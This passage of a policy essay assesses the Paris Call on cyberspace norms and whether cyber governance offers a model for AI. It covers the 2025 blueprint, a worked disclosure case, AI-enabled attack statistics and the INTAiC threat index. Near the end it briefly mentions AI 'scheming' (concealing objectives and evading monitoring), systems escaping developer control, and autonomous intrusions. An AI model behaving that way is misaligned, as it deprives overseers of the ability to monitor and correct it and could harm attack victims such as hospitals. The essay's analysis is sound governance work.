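Members agreed the recommendations by consensus, though taking part did not amount to formal endorsement. They went further than the Call itself by inviting supporters to report on their actions at the 2024 Paris Peace Forum, but reporting was voluntary.

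The obvious place to look for an effect is the Pall Mall Process, which France and the United Kingdom launched in February 2024 to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. The blueprint welcomes a Franco-British initiative to start an international process on this subject and lists participants under both countries, which shows contact between the two efforts. But the governments had already decided to act by the time the blueprint came out, so it cannot have prompted them. It may have influenced the process's later recommendations, though establishing that would require comparing the texts and getting testimony from the drafters.

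### Did anyone behave differently?

The workshops, studies and blueprint are outputs. An effect on behaviour would be a government that called off an operation because of the Call, or a company that fixed its products sooner. No known study compares signatories with non-signatories, or with their own conduct before they signed.

The German Marshall Fund identified part of the reason in 2021, when it noted that no tool existed to map how far supporters observed the principles. Its brief urged the working groups to adopt measurable goals. The examples it gave were a yearly percentage rise in signatories and a target number of meetings with the UN bodies, both of which a group could achieve without changing anyone's behaviour.

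The effect on states would be hard to study well because governments conceal their operations. The states that signed early were also probably already inclined to respect the norms, so a difference between signatories and other states would prove little. Companies would be easier to study. A researcher could compare firms that signed with similar firms that did not, and check whether the signatories were more likely to publish a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, or patched faster, after signing.

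The United States offers a rough before-and-after case. In March 2026, more than four years after signing the Call, it published a strategy that, according to The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*, makes offensive cyber operations a routine instrument of statecraft. The article traces this approach to 2018, before the US signed, and finds it again in the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, so signing had no visible effect on it. The approach did not breach the Call, but its continuity suggests that a major cyber power could sign without changing its policy.

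### Ciglic's turn to consequences

By April 2026 Ciglic was asking governments to do more than agree on norms. She told Help Net Security that deterrence "will not come from louder condemnations". She wanted states to signal limits, call out violations consistently and impose consequences through economic, diplomatic, regulatory and cyber measures. She thought sanctions and indictments had a role but were only some of the options.

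She thinks the penalties should ideally be conditional and reversible. For instance, if intruders keep returning to a network, economic measures might stay in force until the intruders have verifiably left, and tighten or ease depending on how the other side responds. She suggested that the United States designate governments that shelter ransomware gangs as "state sponsors of cybercrime", similar to its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

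This concedes a good deal to the sceptics on enforcement. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from Lewis's own institute, CSIS, takes a similar position, calling for collective responses backed by political weight and sustained engagement. It treats the norm against states knowingly letting attackers use their territory as vital, and Ciglic's proposed designation would enforce that norm.

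But the proposal also fills a gap in her 2021 argument, and the two together make a stronger case for norms than either does alone. A government that means to lift a penalty once the other side changes its behaviour has to say what change it wants, and it can do so by citing an agreed norm. If it names the norm in its attribution, the target knows what to stop doing and third countries can judge whether the penalty is fair.

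Ciglic's interview remarks make a weaker case for the Paris Call. She did not mention it, and the consequences she described are imposed by governments. Companies can supply evidence of who did what, and civil society can document the harm, but most of the Call's supporters cannot impose or lift sanctions.

It is also uncertain whether penalties would work. Microsoft has funded research on the question at two institutes. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial*, published in October 2025, argues that defence and resilience are not enough by themselves, and that deterrence depends on persuading attackers they will lose more than they hope to gain. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, are more cautious and note that it is still disputed how well deterrence works in cyberspace.

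Consistency may be the hardest of Ciglic's conditions to meet. Governments would have to penalise allies as well as rivals, and those that routinely run offensive operations have reason to keep the limits vague.

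## Is the Paris Call a model for AI governance?

Ciglic has said little in public about AI, and no known text of hers connects it to the Paris Call. In April 2026, Help Net Security asked her how state cyber programmes had changed over three years. She said that, among other changes, states and groups aligned with them were using automation and AI tools to scout targets, exploit flaws and run influence operations more persistently. She also said that campaigns had become easier to sustain and that defenders were under more pressure. One of her reasons for wanting standing coordination between governments and companies was that attackers now "move at machine speed".

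Her other remark comes from the undated Microsoft interview with Malisevic. Asked about the future of cyber diplomacy, she pointed to the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) leads and Microsoft helped launch. She said RAISE turns high-level debate into practical safeguards, and "that is where the future of diplomatic discussions is heading". Malisevic, not Ciglic, brought up the Paris Call in that interview, and he did not link it to AI either.

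### What RAISE does

RAISE began in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024 and deals with AI in security and defence. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members, including Ciglic, and adds that some others prefer not to be listed. The listed members include researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a department head at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, and officials from the Dutch, Kenyan and Singaporean governments. RAISE can include people from Russia and China, whose governments never signed the Paris Call, because, unlike the Paris Call, it has no text to sign and taking part implies no position on security or defence.

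The first meeting agreed on six themes, including trust-building, data practices and the human element, and led to a policy brief, UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. RAISE has since held sessions at summits hosted by others and run its own global conferences. At the 2025 conference, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, said involving the technology community from the outset was "absolutely indispensable", according to UN News' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025). UNIDIR also planned to open a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* describes the centre as a place to connect these discussions.

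So far RAISE's listed output consists of meetings and recommendations, and governments and companies would have to act on those recommendations to create the safeguards Ciglic hopes for. RAISE also concentrates on military uses of AI. It is evidence that Ciglic favours the multistakeholder format for AI, but it doesn't show that she thinks the Paris Call's principles would work for AI.

### The 2025 blueprint

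Rice and Lindsey Curtet make that argument much more fully. Their report, written for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, presents cyber policy as a "governance blueprint" for AI risks. Microsoft's contributor was Nicholas Butts, its director of global cybersecurity and AI policy. According to a disclaimer, the conclusions do not necessarily reflect each contributor's views.

They examined the adversarial use of AI, which means using it deliberately to cause harm, and focused mainly on cyberattacks. They drew on five workshops with security companies, officials and academics, held between December 2024 and February 2025, and on their survey of 50 people in the Call's community. In the survey, 83% rated themselves at least fairly confident in judging AI's risks and benefits.

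The authors credit cyber policy with four achievements:

- Regular, consensus-based talks built some trust between governments and gave them contact points for use in a crisis.
- States agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and about 30 have published positions on how it does.
- Companies, academics and civil society gained more of a hearing.
- Smaller groups with a practical task cooperated well. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has 68 members, and Interpol's Cyber Fusion Centre has issued more than 800 reports to police since 2017.

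They also find four shortcomings:

- UN negotiations take years and often end in voluntary norms.
- Governments struggle to rank threats, so a fashionable new risk can draw attention away from ransomware and fraud, which are far more common.
- Rules and technical standards have multiplied without shared definitions.
- Enforcement is weak, partly because attackers are hard to identify and both states and victims disclose too little.

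Most of the achievements belong to the UN, regional bodies, police forces and incident-response teams. The Paris Call brought the authors and experts together, but they do not present it as one of the successes to copy. Their model is two decades of cyber policy, of which the Call is a small part.

Even that wider model has a mixed reputation. A footnote quotes Microsoft's own 2024 book, *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, which says some participants suggested cybersecurity as a comparison because of existing governance efforts and "a perception of mixed results". An impression reported by unnamed people is weak evidence of how well those efforts worked, but it suggests that they thought the failures were worth studying too.

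The survey offers little support for copying the Call's voluntary approach. Most respondents thought there was too little regulation of AI where they lived. The measures they most often requested included international regulation, independent bodies to enforce safety standards, and mandatory transparency and audits. The sample is too small to show much about general opinion, but the respondents came from the Call's own community and wanted measures that the Call does not provide.

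### One case through the five steps

The paper's most practical proposal is a five-step test for deciding whether existing cyber rules can handle an AI risk or governments need new ones. The paper calls the test tentative and does not apply it to a case.

A suitable case came up at a UN roundtable in July 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's security and technology programme and contributed to the 2025 report, asked how AI changes the norm on reporting software flaws. Normally, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a fix before the details become public. Suppose an AI model finds 300 serious flaws in a program that hospitals use, and the small firm that makes it can fix ten a month.

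1. **Check whether existing rules cover the subject.** They do. The UN's 2015 norms call for responsible reporting of flaws, and the Paris Call encourages coordinated disclosure. Neither depends on whether a person or a machine found the flaw.
2. **Ask whether existing measures deal with the whole risk.** They deal with part of it. The firm learns about the flaws before the public does, but the procedure assumes that it can fix them before an attacker finds them too. Another model of similar ability could find the same flaws long before the firm gets through the list.
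3. **Identify the gaps and see whether changes to existing rules could fill them.** The firm needs help ranking the flaws and writing fixes, and the hospitals need other protection for machines they cannot update quickly. New guidance under the existing norm could cover both. It would not settle whether the AI developer should release a model with this ability, because the UN norms address states.
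4. **Compare the costs of adapting the rules and of writing new ones.** Guidance would be quicker than a treaty, though governments would still have to agree on it. Somebody has to pay for the fixes in either case.
5. **Decide, and plan how to carry out the decision.** Governments should adapt the disclosure norm. They should treat the release of the model as a separate problem that may need new rules.

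The test is useful here because it separates the part of the problem that cyber norms can address from the part they were never meant to cover. But it does not define how well an existing rule must work to pass the second step, or who judges. A government that dislikes regulation could stop at that step and declare the matter settled.

At the same roundtable, an official from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency suggested a simpler exercise, asking what each of the 2015 norms means for AI as a tool, a target or a threat. Countries in South-East Asia have already listed the capacities they need to implement each norm, so they could build on that work.

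### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People often compare AI governance with the rules for aviation, chemicals or nuclear technology. Rice and Lindsey Curtet think cyber policy is a closer comparison because it too has had to deal with rapid innovation. Private companies also own much of what matters in both fields, and governments need information from them.

The need is greater with AI because, when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see what users ask it to do and outsiders generally cannot. The 2025 report relied on disclosures from Google and OpenAI to find that attackers were mostly using the companies' models for routine work such as research and troubleshooting. It concludes that governments cannot hold users to account unless developers share this kind of evidence.

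This is a good argument for involving AI companies, but also a reason to be wary of them. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* mentions concerns that US agencies were relying too much on AI companies to explain the technology and its dangers. At the UN roundtable, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that companies selling general-purpose AI benefit from a story that puts their most powerful models at the centre of the security debate. Jernite acknowledged that he has his own interests as an advocate of open models.

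When Microsoft reports a Russian cyberattack, it is mainly describing somebody else's conduct, even if the attackers used a flaw in its software. An AI developer that reports on the misuse of its model is also reporting on how well its own safeguards worked. Governments therefore need a way to check such reports, and the Paris Call does not provide one.

The comparison fails for AI systems that escape their developers' control. The 2025 report sets malfunctions aside and concentrates on deliberate harm. It briefly discusses agentic AI, meaning systems that act without direct human oversight, and "scheming", in which a system conceals its objectives and evades monitoring. The report says that this degree of autonomy would call for urgent analysis of what responsible behaviour means, but it does not provide that analysis, and its five steps apply only to adversarial use.

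These steps would be hard to extend to AI systems that act on their own, because norms, public attribution and penalties all work by influencing governments' choices. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, there may be no hostile government to name. The norm against knowingly letting attackers use one's territory is little help if nobody knew about the attack. It is more useful to ask whether the developer tested the system properly, what the system could access, and who pays for the damage.

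Some of cyber policy still applies to AI. Emergency response teams have to contain an intrusion whatever caused it, and a shared reporting system could record accidents as well as attacks. But these are practical measures, and a declaration of principles like the Paris Call adds little to them.

Persi Paoli described one attempt to fill the gap. In 2026 UNIDIR began working with states and companies on a framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI, which he thought could transfer to cyber. The framework is meant to clarify what states and companies can expect of each other, without new commitments. France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, Clara Chappaz, suggested the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools as a possible example. Her choice of it over the Paris Call is telling. The Pall Mall Process deals with one trade and the companies in it, so it is easier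 to say what each participant should do.

### How the 2025 premise has aged

The case for adapting existing rules rested on a premise from the workshops that AI was unlikely to change the "core nature" of cyber risk, at least in the short term. Attackers would keep the same aims and targets and do the same kinds of damage, but they would work faster and strike more often, and less skilled people could join them.

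By July 2026 the Forum was describing misuse on an industrial scale. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper, gives several figures from security companies and government testers:

- In the fastest intrusions, the median time between breaking in and taking data had fallen to 72 minutes, roughly a quarter of what it had been a year earlier.
- Operations by adversaries using AI rose by about 89% in 2025.
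- The length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months at the start of 2026. Three months earlier the estimate had been closer to eight.
- In a British government test, one of Anthropic's models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no live defenders.

The white paper says that fully autonomous attacks were still uncommon outside the laboratory. It also argues that nobody can yet measure how much AI adds to an attack, which weakens some of its own figures. A rise in operations that involve AI shows that attackers like the tools, but the attackers might have done as much damage without them.

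The 2025 premise still holds if read narrowly. Workshop participants expected changes in the speed and volume of attacks and the number of attackers. In the white paper, Interpol says AI accelerates existing criminal markets and is not a separate category of threat. Reports from November 2026 are consistent with this. The EU's cybersecurity agency says AI is industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). But Hakmeh (2026) points out in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that most attacks still exploit old, familiar weaknesses.

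The conclusion looks weaker than the premise. A hospital with three hours to install a fix faces the same kind of attack as one with three weeks, but it needs help much faster. The Paris Peace Forum now observes that AI's cyber capabilities change within weeks while international processes run for years. Contact points between governments help only if officials have time to use them, and the Forum warns that shorter decision times could push governments to react prematurely during a crisis.

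The white paper also discusses a problem that the 2025 report had largely set aside. As AI systems choose more of their own actions, they may act in ways their developers and operators did not intend, whether an attacker or a defender is using them. The Forum says this connects cyber policy to the wider work on AI alignment and control. It does not propose a way to govern such systems, and its new project is mainly about misuse.

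### INTAiC and its threat index

That project is the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC). The Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched it on 8 July, citing "the spirit of the Paris Call" and the International AI Safety Report as its foundations. Contributors include experts from Microsoft, which also helps fund the Forum, along with security companies, AI safety groups and the civil society organisation Protect.ngo.

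INTAiC exists because the evidence about any one attack is usually scattered. An AI developer may notice a user asking for help with malicious code but never learn whether the code worked. A network security company can see suspicious traffic, and the maker of the antivirus software on the victim's computer can see what the code did there, but neither can usually tell whether AI helped write the code. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can see almost nothing of how their models are used after release.

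The network plans to combine these observations in an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index. It will use the findings to brief the UN's Global Mechanism, the G7 and other forums, and will train officials in countries with less expertise. A separate strand concerns research in the public interest. For every $400 invested each year in making AI more capable, philanthropies spend about $1 on safety and security research, and almost none of that goes to work on cyber, according to a second white paper from the Paris Peace Forum (2026).

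This is a more promising use of the Paris Call's format than another list of principles, because companies and civil society groups hold evidence that governments lack. But it keeps the Call's main weakness, because partners contribute only what they already publish or choose to share, and each controls its own data. A company whose model played a part in an embarrassing incident has the least reason to volunteer the details. Rice and Lindsey Curtet had themselves noted that many jurisdictions had recently moved from voluntary to mandatory reporting of cyber incidents.

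The Paris Peace Forum planned to unveil the first Index at its annual meeting in Paris on 10–11 November 2026. As of early December, there is no public sign of the Index. It may have come out late or gone only to participants.

President Macron was meanwhile pursuing a more demanding agenda. He invited researchers and industry figures to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* appears to describe the same talks, which had around 50 participants, including heads of government and leaders of major AI labs. Macron said the participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Independent assessments could examine how a model behaves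 when nobody is trying to misuse it, which neither the 2025 blueprint nor INTAiC's index is designed to do.
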